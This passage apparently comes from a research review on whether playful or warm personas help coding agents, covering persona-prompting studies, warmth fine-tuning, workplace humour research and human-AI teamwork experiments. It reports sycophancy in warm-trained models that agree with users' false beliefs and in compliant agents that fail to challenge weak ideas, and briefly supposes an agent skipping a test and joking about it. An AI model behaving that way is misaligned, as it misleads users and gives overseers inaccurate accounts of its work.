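All 18 descriptions changed scores in the same direction, but the researchers compared them all with the same single run of the neutral prompt. If that run scored high by chance, all 18 descriptions would look slightly harmful. The researchers checked for variation by running a sample of 30 problems three times and found no systematic differences, but a sample that small could not rule out a shift of one or two points. Repeating the neutral prompt several times on all 1,055 problems would have shown whether the original run was unusually high.

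### Persona prompts on factual and reasoning tasks

Outside programming, researchers have mostly tested expert roles, such as telling a model to answer as a doctor. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed, and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that personas had small and unpredictable effects on multiple-choice questions. Basil and colleagues (2025) concluded that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that expert personas helped with tasks that depend on alignment training, which teaches a model how to respond to people, but made models worse at retrieving knowledge.

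Ji and colleagues also ran their own experiment with more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Both versions contained the same formal requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences, a forbidden word or a set closing phrase. A program checked whether the responses met these requirements, and another language model graded the content.

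Assigning a role generally made the models' answers more expert. In one example, the user asked for a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction method. When asked to answer "as a data scientist", it chose techniques suited to the data and warned that the standard fluid treatment could endanger patients with brain injuries. On a scale of expert depth, GPT-5.4 gained 7.7 points and the four Qwen models gained between 18 and 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve on this scale, and its accuracy and task-completion scores fell by almost five points.

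At the same time, the share of responses that met the formal requirements fell by 17 to 30 percentage points across all eight models. Longer answers did not explain the decline. It was largest for requirements about the content of the response and smaller for those about its form. The models also tended to add specific, unsupported details, most often statistics. This effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for length, because the models said more in character and so had more opportunities to make things up.

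Developers give coding agents many standing rules, such as which files to leave alone or which library to use. If a persona made an agent overlook these rules, the code could pass its tests and still be unacceptable. However, this experiment used mostly artificial requirements about wording and format, and its personas were professions. It is still unknown whether a joking persona makes an agent neglect a project's rules, though this would be fairly easy to test.

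A different method gave nearly the opposite result for instruction-following. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified artificial neurons associated with high or low levels of each Big Five trait, and strengthened or suppressed them while the model was working rather than using prompts. In four models of moderate size, all ten resulting personalities improved instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, but did worse on a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion caused the largest drop, 39.5 points.

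High and low levels of the same trait both helped with instructions and both harmed reasoning, so the traits themselves are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Interfering with the neurons may have had its own effect. The traits did make some difference, because models usually did better with high openness and extraversion than with low. These two traits are the closest to a playful manner, but the comparison doesn't show that a playful model does better than an unaltered one. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and at that size the effects on reasoning had almost disappeared. Models in current coding agents are probably far larger.

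### Training a model to be warm

The strongest evidence that a trained style can harm accuracy concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained warmer versions of Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

The researchers took 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer, with explicit instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language, validation and words such as "we". The researchers then fine-tuned the five models to imitate these rewrites. To confirm that the training had made the models warmer, they used human ratings and an automatic measure that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow phrases like "My friend said" than phrases like "The stranger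 said".

The researchers then asked the original and warm models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be checked. The warm models had higher error rates in every area, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase, after allowing for differences between models and tasks, was 7.43 points.

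The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of such a mistake. Asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model corrected the user and said he had died in Berlin. The warm model suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified documents supported this. Both the university's summary and the paper's abstract give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, considerably more than the average of 7.43 points for questions without added personal remarks.

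The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals grew when users expressed a false belief. The researchers added sentences such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Both versions made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when users expressed sadness, but narrowed to 5.24 points when they expressed deference to the model.

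This part of the experiment has the clearest parallel in programming. Developers often include a diagnosis in their requests, such as that a bug must be in the cache. A model that has learned to agree with the user could then change the wrong part of the program. Unlike the models in the experiment, a coding agent can run the program and find out that the cache works. It is unknown whether a warm agent would run this check as often as a plain one.

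### Was warmth really the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained "cold" versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower, depending on the model and the condition.

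Answer length was not the main cause either. Warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But after adjustment for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

The cold control does not show which part of the warm style caused the additional mistakes. The rewritten answers contained validating language as well as friendliness, so the models may have learned to approve of what users said, and some of the effect would then be closer to sycophancy than to kindness. This explains the mistakes on plain questions less well, because those questions contained no opinion to agree with. Rewriting may also have weakened some corrections in the training data. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, which would catch frequent distortions but perhaps not rare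 ones.

The researchers also tried making the same three models warm with a system prompt, using the instructions that GPT-4o had followed when rewriting the answers. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the effect was weaker and varied more between models and tasks. Accuracy fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Asking for a warm tone in an instruction file thus probably carries a smaller risk than training a model to be warm, though not a negligible one.

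Standard tests mostly did not reveal the problem. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (math word problems). The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Writing a function to a specification is in some ways like solving a mathematical problem, because the model works through several steps towards a result that is either right or wrong, so a warm model's code might be largely unaffected. Explaining a bug, judging a developer's plan or reporting on finished work is more like the open questions on which the warm models did badly. This is only an analogy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know which features of a task trigger the effect, and they used settings that allow more random variation for the open questions than for the standard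 tests.

The experiment has further limits as evidence about coding agents. All five models date from 2024, their answers to the open questions were short, and none of the tasks involved programming. Companies may also train models for warmth and accuracy together, which the researchers did not do.

Most importantly, warmth and playfulness are different traits. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language in human writing often goes together with avoiding disagreement, so a model trained to write warmly may also learn to avoid disagreement. Jokes often involve exaggeration or statements that nobody means literally, so a model trained to joke might become less precise without becoming more agreeable. Teasing can even make it easier to contradict someone. The results for warmth are a reason to test playful training, but they do not predict what the test would find.

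### Humorous models without a coding test

At least one research group has trained models to be humorous and released them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models 11 personas, each defined by about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered many questions while following these statements, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own usual ones. They then trained the small model on descriptions it wrote of its new character and on conversations it held with itself.

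The humorous persona uses playful analogies, gentle banter and jokes about itself, even when the topic is serious. It is also explicitly warm, so testing it alone would not separate the effects of humour from those of friendliness. One of the 11 personas is sarcastic and could serve as a comparison. When users told the models to drop any role-play, models trained on a persona tended to stay in character, while those given one in the system prompt often returned to an ordinary assistant's manner.

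However, the researchers measured general ability for only three of the personas, not including the humorous one. The closest was "loving", a gentle persona that validates feelings. They conclude that it did not reduce ability, and the changes were small on most of the five tests. But on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, the loving version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 47.4%, compared with 54.7% for the original. Ibrahim and colleagues also found more errors on questions from this test after training for warmth. The other two models in the persona study showed no such decline, and Qwen improved by more than ten points on a different test, so the pattern is inconsistent.

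Maiya and colleagues did not include any programming tasks, but they name programming and agent tasks as possible next steps. Because the trained models are public, anyone could test the humorous version and the original on the same programming problems. However, the models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and are too weak for much of the work developers now give agents.

With a current agent, researchers would have to look at complete tasks, since small effects can add up over many steps. Suppose, hypothetically, that a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 37% of such tasks. If a playful persona lowered this to 98.5%, a difference that few of the experiments described here could detect, the agent would complete about 22%. Real agents can often recover from a wrong step by running the tests and trying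 again, so the loss would probably be smaller. The loss would also depend on whether the persona affected how often the agent checked its work.

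## Humour, rapport and team effectiveness among people at work

A playful persona could leave an agent's code unchanged and still improve the finished software, if it made the developer work better. Human teams make this seem likely, because colleagues who work well together often joke with each other. The reasoning from workplaces to coding agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humour improves a team's results.
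2. It does so through its effect on the people who hear it.
3. Humour that an agent produces on instruction has the same effect.
4. A playful agent therefore improves results.

Researchers can use studies of workplace humour to test whether humour improves results and whether it does so through its effect on the listener. These studies concern people joking with other people, so they cannot establish whether a coding assistant's jokes have the same effect.

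### Rapport and team effectiveness

Team effectiveness means the quality of a team's results, such as whether its software works and arrives on time. Some researchers also count members' satisfaction, but a satisfied team can still produce faulty software. In *Meeting mirth*, Allen (2019) surveyed working adults and found that humour in meetings was associated with greater satisfaction with those meetings. This association does not show whether the meetings led to better decisions.

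Rapport is what people mean when they say they "clicked" with someone. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, divide it into three parts. Mutual attention means people focus on each other and take an interest in what the other says or does. Positivity is mutual friendliness and care. Coordination means the exchange runs smoothly because each person can predict and respond to the other. The parts can occur separately. For example, old friends in a heated argument may be well coordinated without being friendly at that moment. People competing to tell a newcomer a funny story are friendly but badly coordinated.

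Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that the relative importance of rapport's components changes as people get to know each other. Strangers expect friendliness and forgive some awkwardness, so positivity counts for more at first. Later, people feel freer to disagree and judge their rapport more by how smoothly they interact. Attention matters throughout. They derived this sequence from theories of how relationships develop, but their own data concerned only the link between nonverbal behaviour and positivity.

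Jokes mainly add positivity. If the theory also holds for agents, a playful manner should help rapport most in a developer's first sessions. After several months, the agent's working style should matter more, such as whether it follows the project's habits and asks questions at convenient times.

### Surveys of humour and performance

Most of the evidence linking humour to good work comes from questionnaires. *A meta-analysis of positive humor in the workplace* (Mesmer-Magnus, Glew and Viswesvaran, 2012) combined 49 sets of results covering 8,532 people. Employees with more positive humour tended to perform better, belong to more cohesive groups and report less stress and burnout. Employees whose supervisors used humour also tended to perform better and be more satisfied.

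Megan Paul's *Humor* (QIC-WD, 2020), a summary of this research for the child welfare field, describes the link between employees' humour and their performance as moderate. Supervisors' humour was less strongly linked to subordinates' performance than to their satisfaction and their opinion of the supervisor.

The results for employees' own humour are hard to apply to a coding agent. In most humour questionnaires, people describe themselves by responding to items such as "My humorous outlook on life keeps me from getting overly upset". People who agree with this use humour to cope with setbacks, an ability they would not necessarily gain from hearing an agent's jokes. A supervisor's humour is a closer comparison, because subordinates, like the agent's users, hear humour that isn't their own.

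The master's thesis *A Leader, a Follower, and Some Humor Walk into a Meta-Analysis* (Hayes, 2021) gives more detail about leaders. Hayes combined 67 samples totalling 21,121 people and separated positive humour, which harms nobody, from negative humour, such as insults and hurtful teasing. The table shows the estimated correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, corrected for imprecise questionnaires.

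| Outcome | Positive leader humour | Negative leader humour |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's performance | 0.60 | −0.17 |
| Quality of the relationship between leader and follower | 0.52 | −0.29 |
| Follower's trust in the leader | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Follower's job satisfaction | 0.29 | −0.26 |
| Follower's engagement with the work | 0.23 | −0.08 |
| Follower's performance of assigned work | 0.21 | −0.10 |
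| Follower's counterproductive behaviour | 0.11 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.21 is fairly small. If humour and performance both follow a bell curve, an employee whose leader jokes more than average has about a 57% chance of performing better than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.60, a leader who jokes more than average has about a 70% chance of performing better than average.

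The larger correlations in the table mostly concern the leader and the relationship, and the smaller ones concern the followers' work. One reason may be that employees who like their leader rate them as both funny and competent, which would raise the larger correlations even if nobody worked better. A playful coding agent might likewise improve developers' opinion of it more than their results. Positive humour correlated about twice as strongly with trust as with followers' performance. Extra trust is useful only if the leader deserves it, and these correlations do not show whether the leaders did.

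The results also depend on how questionnaires ask about humour. In *The state of research on leader humor*, Kong, Cooper and Sosik distinguish a leader's sense of humour, which is a trait, from the humour a leader expresses. Some questionnaires ask employees whether they agree that their leader is humorous, and others ask how often the leader jokes. Hayes found that positive humour correlated with employees' voluntary efforts beyond their assigned work at 0.41 when researchers asked about agreement, but at 0.24 when they asked about frequency. For employees' good mood, the correlation was higher for frequency (0.44) than for agreement (0.20). A developer who switches on a playful persona changes how often the agent jokes, so the frequency results are probably the better guide.

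Two newer meta-analyses rely on the same kind of evidence. *Are Positive and Negative Leader Humor Two Different Coins?* (2025) combined 161 samples with 45,759 followers and found a correlation of −0.07 between leaders' positive and negative humour. Leaders who joke kindly are therefore only slightly less likely than others to joke cruelly, so researchers have to measure the two separately. *Sparking Innovation Through Humor* (2026) combined 45 samples with 12,696 people and found that leaders' humour correlated with both creativity and innovative behaviour among employees, but more strongly with creativity. The link with creativity was weaker in national cultures that try to avoid uncertainty, so even a well-liked persona may not suit developers everywhere.

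### Why the correlations may not reflect an effect of humour

Paul points out that researchers had studied only what humour is associated with, not whether it influences results. Hayes likewise calls for more experiments and studies that follow people over time.

Good results may cause the humour, since people joke more readily when a project is going well. Capable leaders may also be funnier. Bitterly, Brooks and Schweitzer (2017), in *Risky Business*, cite earlier research linking successful humour to intelligence and school performance. A leader's general style is another likely cause. In Hayes's data, positive humour correlated at 0.45 with transformational leadership, in which leaders encourage followers, show concern for them and help them develop their abilities. These habits could improve a team's work even without jokes, and instructing a coding assistant to be playful adds only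 the jokes.

In *Getting A Laugh*, Robinson and Smith-Lovin analysed task discussions in six-person groups and found that joking was related to status, with men and active participants joking more. If a team's most influential members do most of the joking, a link between humour and results could partly reflect how influence is distributed within the team.

### What follows a joke in a team meeting

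In *How fun are your meetings?*, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen (2014) observed humour directly instead of asking people to remember it. They filmed 54 regular team meetings in organisations and coded the jokes, laughter and other contributions in the order they occurred. They also collected ratings of the teams' performance soon after the meetings, and again from the teams' supervisors two years later.

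The researchers looked for patterns using lag sequential analysis, which compares how often one event follows another with how often it would by chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that laughter makes up 5% of all events in a meeting. If jokes had no influence on laughter, laughter would follow about 5% of jokes. If it follows 40% instead, joking and laughing form a pattern. A typical pattern in the real meetings was a joke, then laughter, then another joke.

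After such exchanges, team members were more likely than usual to encourage each other, structure the discussion and propose new solutions. Teams with more of these patterns also received better performance ratings soon after the meeting and two years later. Neither the number of jokes alone nor the amount of laughter alone predicted performance.

The link between humour and performance also depended on job insecurity. More humour patterns went with better performance in teams whose members felt their jobs were safe, but not in teams with high job insecurity. The researchers did not vary job security themselves, so insecure teams may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the same kind of joking may not help every team.

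This is better evidence than most surveys offer, because the researchers recorded what came directly after a joke. A difference in skill between two teams cannot easily explain why new ideas follow jokes within a single meeting. However, the team might have been about to move on anyway, and people may joke just when they have settled a difficult point. The performance ratings are less conclusive, since a skilled team could both joke well in one meeting and earn good ratings two years later. The ratings also came from people's judgement, not from an objective measure such as a count of faulty products.

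The study suggests how a playful agent might have to behave. Jokes alone were not enough, and colleagues had to respond and join in. A coding agent cannot hear a developer laugh, so it can react only if the developer types something back, as the LessWrong post in favour of whimsy recommends. An agent that adds a joke to every report regardless of replies is more like the teams with many jokes than the teams with many exchanges.

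Barbara Plester and Janet Sayers (2007) studied banter in the IT industry. They focused on its social functions, such as helping newcomers fit in, and did not measure whether the software got better.

Gheorghe and Curșeu (2024), in *From I to we in humor research*, reviewed research on humour in groups. They list greater cohesion, a shared identity and collective coping among the consequences of humour, but mention only "potential effects on team performance".

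### Whether humour changes the hearer's work

To show that hearing humour affects how people work, researchers need to expose some people to it and not others, then compare what the two groups do. Cheng and Wang (2015) did this in two laboratory experiments with a total of 124 students at an Australian university, reported in *Examining the Energizing Effects of Humor*.

In the first experiment Fatovic describes in *446 Work Hard, Play Hard*, students watched either a funny or a neutral video and then made predictions on a computer. They believed the task would end once they had answered ten questions in a row correctly. Those who had seen the funny video kept trying for longer, and their amusement statistically accounted for the difference. Humour also increased persistence in a second task. In the second experiment, the effect was stronger for students who habitually use humour to keep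 their spirits up.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Energizing Effect of Humor*, Cheng and Wang contrast their results with the traditional view that humour distracts people from their goals, and conclude that it is "energizing". Their experiments provide causal evidence, which the surveys lack, but they tested few students, who watched the video before the task. A joke in an agent's progress report comes during the work, when it might interrupt the developer's thinking as well as energize them.

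Persistence does not always produce good work. A joke that makes debugging more bearable may help a developer keep looking until they find the cause of a rare crash, but it may also lead them to keep asking the agent to repair an approach they should have abandoned. Cheng and Wang measured willingness to continue and did not test whether people knew when to stop.

Amusement may have this effect by restoring self-control after tiring work, but the evidence for this is weak. In another laboratory experiment, a funny video improved people's mood but did not change the loss of self-control caused by an earlier task. The idea that self-control runs down with use has also become doubtful. When Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) coordinated a test of it across 23 laboratories, the average effect was close to zero. Amusement could still make people persist in some other way, such as by making a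 dull task more pleasant.

*Laugh and the workplace laughs with you* (Fradera, 2012) describes the "Humour Wheel", a theory by Christopher Robert and James Wilbanks that funny incidents have a cumulative positive effect. This would favour an agent that makes many small jokes over a long session. Robert and Wilbanks based the theory on earlier research and did not run an experiment to test it.

Some of humour's effects on a hearer are unhelpful. Bitterly and colleagues cite research in which good feeling improved people's evaluations of others and drew their attention away from negative information. Similarly, in an experiment on financial reporting, investors processed information about a company more thoroughly when a manager's joke failed than when it succeeded, and their valuations responded more to the facts. For a developer reading a report about failing tests, a successful joke could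 therefore be worse than a failed one. The experiment involved neither code nor a coding agent, but it shows why an effect on the hearer does not establish that the work has improved.

### Cohesion and psychological safety

Humour might also improve results indirectly by making a team more cohesive. Cohesion is the extent to which members feel attached to each other and committed to the team's task. Gheorghe and Curșeu list it as both a source and a consequence of humour in groups, so if the two are correlated, either could be causing the other.

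Meta-analyses have found a positive but modest relationship between team cohesion and performance. Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper (1994) concluded that commitment to the task explained this relationship better than how much members liked each other. They also found that good performance seemed to increase cohesion more than cohesion increased performance. Daniel Beal and colleagues (2003) partly disagreed, finding that liking had its own relationship with performance. In their analysis, cohesion had a correlation of about 0.30 with how team members behaved while working, but only about 0.17 with the final outcome.

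These figures limit how much humour could improve team outcomes through cohesion alone. Suppose that raising a team's humour by one standard deviation raised its cohesion by 0.30 standard deviations, and that the whole correlation of 0.17 reflected an effect of cohesion on outcomes. Outcomes would then improve by 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The 0.30 figure is an assumption, and treating the whole correlation as causal is generous. Even if a benefit this small were real, an experiment with a few dozen teams would almost certainly miss it.

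A related idea is psychological safety, the shared belief that members can take personal risks in front of the team, such as admitting a mistake or asking a basic question. Amy Edmondson (1999) studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety were more likely to seek feedback and discuss errors, and that teams that did so tended to perform better. Lance Frazier and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples and also found that psychological safety was associated with better performance. Friendly joking could show people that their mistakes will be forgiven, but mockery could lead them to hide their mistakes.

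This benefit probably carries over poorly to a developer working alone with an agent. People hesitate to ask colleagues basic questions because they fear looking incompetent to someone whose opinion affects them. A coding agent has no influence on a developer's promotion, so most developers already risk little by asking it. Making the agent funnier can only remove whatever embarrassment remains. Humour might matter more for beginners, or in companies where managers read the session logs.

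### When jokes do harm

Bitterly and colleagues ran eight experiments on how jokes affect the joker's status, meaning the respect and esteem they get from others. They start from the theory that people find something funny when it breaks a norm but seems harmless. A joke can therefore fail because it is too mild to be recognised as a joke, boring or offensive.

In the experiments, successful jokes made people seem more confident and competent, which raised their status. Inappropriate jokes also made people seem confident, but less competent, and lowered their status. Entrepreneur reports that laughter from others softened the damage from an inappropriate joke, and that an appropriate joke that got no laugh rarely harmed the joker.

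People find it hard to tell in advance which jokes will be appropriate. In a pilot survey, Bitterly and colleagues asked 200 working adults to recall a joke that a coworker had told. All but one could, and 74% of the jokes were from the past month. Research assistants rated how suitable each joke was for a coworker to tell, and 27% fell below the midpoint of the scale. The jokes people remember may not be typical, but many of them were evidently unsuitable for work.

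The same joke can also succeed for one person and fail for another. Robert's research at the University of Missouri, summarised in *The challenge of humor in the workplace for women* (2022), found that using humour at work was harder for women than for men. Reactions could depend on the woman's perceived status and on whether she directed her humour towards other women. Yang, Rhee and colleagues (2025) studied leaders who misjudged how their subordinates perceived their positive humour. They linked this misjudgement to subordinates' negative feelings towards the leader and argued that even well-meant humour may be ineffective.

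A coding agent has even less information about its audience than a misguided manager does, because it cannot see faces and often has only the developer's request and instruction files. It may also keep repeating a joke after a colleague would have noticed that it had grown tiresome. The model behind Codex, for example, kept mentioning goblins until OpenAI forbade it.

Bitterly and colleagues reason that a joke signals confidence because the joker risks embarrassment. A coding assistant does not risk embarrassment, so developers should not infer from its jokes that it is sure of its work. They may do so anyway if they respond to it as they would to a colleague. The experiments did not include machines, so this possibility still needs testing.

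Humour can also affect how seriously people take rules. Hu's review, *Leader humor*, identifies three beneficial and three harmful ways a leader's humour affects followers. Kai Chi Yam and colleagues (2018) studied one harmful effect in China and the United States, surveying employees in three waves. A leader's sense of humour was associated with a better relationship with employees and more engagement with the work, but also with a belief that breaking norms at work was acceptable. Employees who believed this reported more misconduct. The strength of these links depended on how aggressive the leader's humour was.

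Other researchers expected positive humour from leaders to reduce counterproductive behaviour. Hayes describes the argument that employees who feel welcome have less desire to harm their organisation, and cites a 2015 study by Filipe Sobral and Gazi Islam in support. Across four samples with 774 people, however, Hayes found a correlation of 0.11 between positive leader humour and counterproductive behaviour. This is slightly unfavourable to humour, but the results varied so much that the relationship may be absent or reversed in some workplaces.

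On a software team, an agent's jokes about the test suite might make it seem acceptable to skip a test or a code review. An agent lacks a leader's authority to excuse such a shortcut, so its jokes should have less influence. But a coding agent can also take the shortcut itself and joke about it in the same message. Nobody appears to have studied whether the joke makes developers object less.

### What a coding agent lacks as a colleague

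If humour improves results in human teams, part of the benefit may depend on the relationship between the people joking. A colleague who jokes about a risky release may have to help repair it at midnight, so joking can be a way to show willingness to face the consequences together. A coding assistant doesn't share those consequences, and the developer has to answer for the release alone or with human colleagues.

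A colleague also has a reputation to protect. Someone who jokes about mistakes and keeps making them loses the team's respect, so an experienced engineer's light tone can be a sign of competence. An agent's tone, however, comes from its training and instructions, which produce it whether or not the agent checked its work. A particular joke from Codex is therefore not a reliable sign of care, even though OpenAI can lose customers if Codex performs badly.

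Relationships at work are also reciprocal. In Hayes's data, positive humour correlated at 0.52 with a relationship in which leader and follower develop trust, respect and obligations to each other. A person who has received help or encouragement may return it weeks later. An agent can joke back, but it doesn't acquire an obligation to the developer, and it starts the next session with no memory of the exchange unless something carries information over.

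The 2025 meta-analysis of leader humour found that humour affects followers through two connected routes, their good mood and their relationship with the leader. An agent cannot fully reproduce a relationship of mutual obligation, but it may be able to improve a developer's mood. In Cheng and Wang's experiment, students persisted longer after watching a funny video, without any relationship being involved. The workplace evidence is therefore more encouraging for the claim that a playful agent helps people persist than for the claim that it becomes a valued member of the team.

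Another difficulty is that most of these surveys studied people who joked of their own accord, not people whom researchers had instructed to be funny. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues urge caution when organisations try to cultivate humour, partly because derogatory or sexist jokes can raise legal concerns. Instructing an assistant to be playful in its system prompt is an attempt to cultivate humour in every session, including those in which a sensible colleague would not joke.

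A developer may nevertheless feel rapport with the agent. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal note that people can display interest and warmth they do not feel, and that this can make the other person feel rapport. They argue that coordination is harder to fake because it requires the ability to adopt the other's perspective. A developer judging whether an agent is a good partner would therefore learn more from how well it anticipates the project's needs than from how much fun it is to talk to.

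## How well people and AI agents with personalities work together

The argument from workplaces to coding agents assumes that people respond to an agent's jokes as they would to a colleague's. John Morkes and two colleagues tested this in the 1990s by telling two groups the same jokes and letting only one group believe that a person was telling them. Later researchers gave agents humour or other traits and measured what people achieved with them. Only two of these research groups varied the jokes themselves, and the only one to study programming had 11 participants.

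### The same jokes from a person and from a computer

*Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) summarises four experiments in which people worked on a task with a partner over a network. The researchers wrote the partner's comments in advance, with jokes for some participants and without them for others. Participants believed the partner was a person in another room in two experiments, while in the other two the researchers told them it was a computer.

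Participants who thought they had a human partner liked a joking partner more, felt more similar to them and reported more cooperation. They also made more jokes themselves, but the jokes didn't change how long they took or how much effort they put in. The results with a computer partner were generally similar, so humour made the computer more likable without distracting people from the task.

People were still less sociable towards the computer, showed less amusement and felt less similar to it than people who believed they had a human partner. In the first pair of experiments, they also spent less time on the task. Nass's work had given rise to the theory that people respond identically to computers and humans, and Morkes concluded that this theory needed revising. Morkes compared separate experiments, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to these results.

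Two of the experiments also included jokes that participants did not find funny. These jokes had little effect when they came from a supposedly human partner, except that participants replied less sociably.

The premise therefore holds for liking, though people reacted more weakly to the computer. There is little reason to expect better work, because even the supposed colleague's jokes did not make people try harder or finish sooner. None of these measures covers the quality of their work.

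### A pupil that joked

Ceha, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Can a Humorous Conversational Agent Enhance Learning Experience and Outcomes?*, had people spend about 40 minutes teaching a chatbot called Sigma to classify rocks. After each exchange, Sigma had an 80% chance of adding a remark. The remark was a friendly pun about rocks in one group, a joke about Sigma's own stupidity in another, and a plain comment, such as that the topic was interesting, in the third. Sigma was equally curious, enthusiastic and talkative in all three groups, so the study isolates the effect of humour better than most. The researchers analysed data from 53 participants.

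People who heard the puns chose to teach for longer, but quiz scores rose by similar amounts in all three groups. The people who heard puns did not like Sigma more or report making more effort. Relative to the time they spent, they compared two rocks, one of the more demanding exercises, less often than the group with the plain Sigma. Six of the 18 people in the pun group wanted fewer jokes, and one said the jokes wasted time.

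Sigma's jokes about itself had a worse effect. People in this group were less likely to enjoy teaching, and one said the jokes "made me feel like I wasn't doing a good job". They more often explained things in their own words, which takes effort. But they less often used the buttons for quizzing Sigma and correcting what it had learned, even though a developer might be expected to check an agent more carefully if it keeps joking about its incompetence.

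With 17 or 18 people per group and dozens of comparisons, some of these differences could be due to chance. Quizzing a pupil also differs from reviewing code, because a pupil's mistake does not break anything. Still, the puns increased the time people spent without improving their results, which is a reason to measure time, checking and results separately.

### Social talk with an AI partner

Friendly conversation can make teamwork between people easier. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) examined whether the same is true with an AI agent. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Teams with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than teams of two people.

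Pairs of people who exchanged more interpersonal messages, such as those that built rapport or expressed concern, were more productive. But among teams with an agent, those that exchanged more of these messages produced fewer advertisements and scored lower on every measure of quality.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that rapport with an agent helps in the way rapport with a colleague does. However, Ju and Aral randomised only the partner, not the style of conversation. They also hid the partner's identity until the end, and people who recognised the agent as an AI chatted less and focused more on the task. Those who chatted most may therefore have mistaken the agent for a person, which could have hurt their results in other ways. The finding is also more relevant to the long exchanges of banter that the LessWrong post recommends than to a single joke in a progress report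 that needs no reply.

### The personality-pairing experiment

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, looked more closely at the teams with an agent, which comprised 1,258 people and produced 7,266 advertisements. Before the task, each person answered ten questions about their Big Five traits. The researchers then randomly set each of the agent's five traits to high or low, which gave 32 possible personalities, and described the assigned personality in GPT-4o's prompt.

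Each person shared a workspace with an agent for 40 minutes. Every ten seconds, the program prompted the agent to send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. Only the person could submit an advertisement. Afterwards, 1,168 other people rated the advertisements from 1 to 7 for their text, their image and how likely the rater was to click on them. Each advertisement received at least three ratings.

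Averaged over all the people, agents with high extraversion led to better text and agents with high conscientiousness led to worse text. The effects also depended on the person:

| Person's trait | Agent's trait | Estimated pairing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Overall quality lower by 0.39 standard deviations |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Overall quality lower by 0.29 |
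| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | Overall quality lower by 0.26 |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | Better text |
| Openness | Conscientiousness | Better text |
| Openness | Agreeableness | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Extraversion | Worse text |
| Agreeableness | Openness | Worse images |

The largest effect, 0.39 standard deviations, is about 0.57 points on the seven-point scale. It is easy to misread. In Ju and Aral's model, the effect of giving the agent a trait is

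*a* + *b* × *T*

where *T* is the person's own score on a trait, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *b* is the pairing effect. The figure of 0.39 therefore describes how much worse a highly conscientious agent worked out for the most extraverted person possible than for the least extraverted. Two people half the scale apart would differ by only about 0.20 standard deviations.

Participants did not seem to notice these differences. No pairing had a significant effect on their answers to a questionnaire about the teamwork after correction for multiple comparisons. So a developer's sense of working well with a particular persona may be a poor guide to whether the work is better.

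Ju and Aral had a language model label the chat messages to find out what had gone wrong in the three worst pairings. In each, the agent questioned the person slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent with a low level of the same trait. The researchers suggest that these agents were more compliant and sycophantic, and so did not challenge weak ideas. The experiment cannot confirm this because the researchers did not vary how much the agents disagreed.

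Ju and Aral also ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements whose text scored one standard deviation higher for quality had a 7.0% higher click-through rate (the share of viewings that led to a click). The largest pairing effect on text quality was 0.39 standard deviations, so they estimate that it would change the click-through rate by about 2.7%. This estimate combines the effect on quality with a correlation between quality and clicks, so it is less certain than a direct comparison of clicks between pairings.

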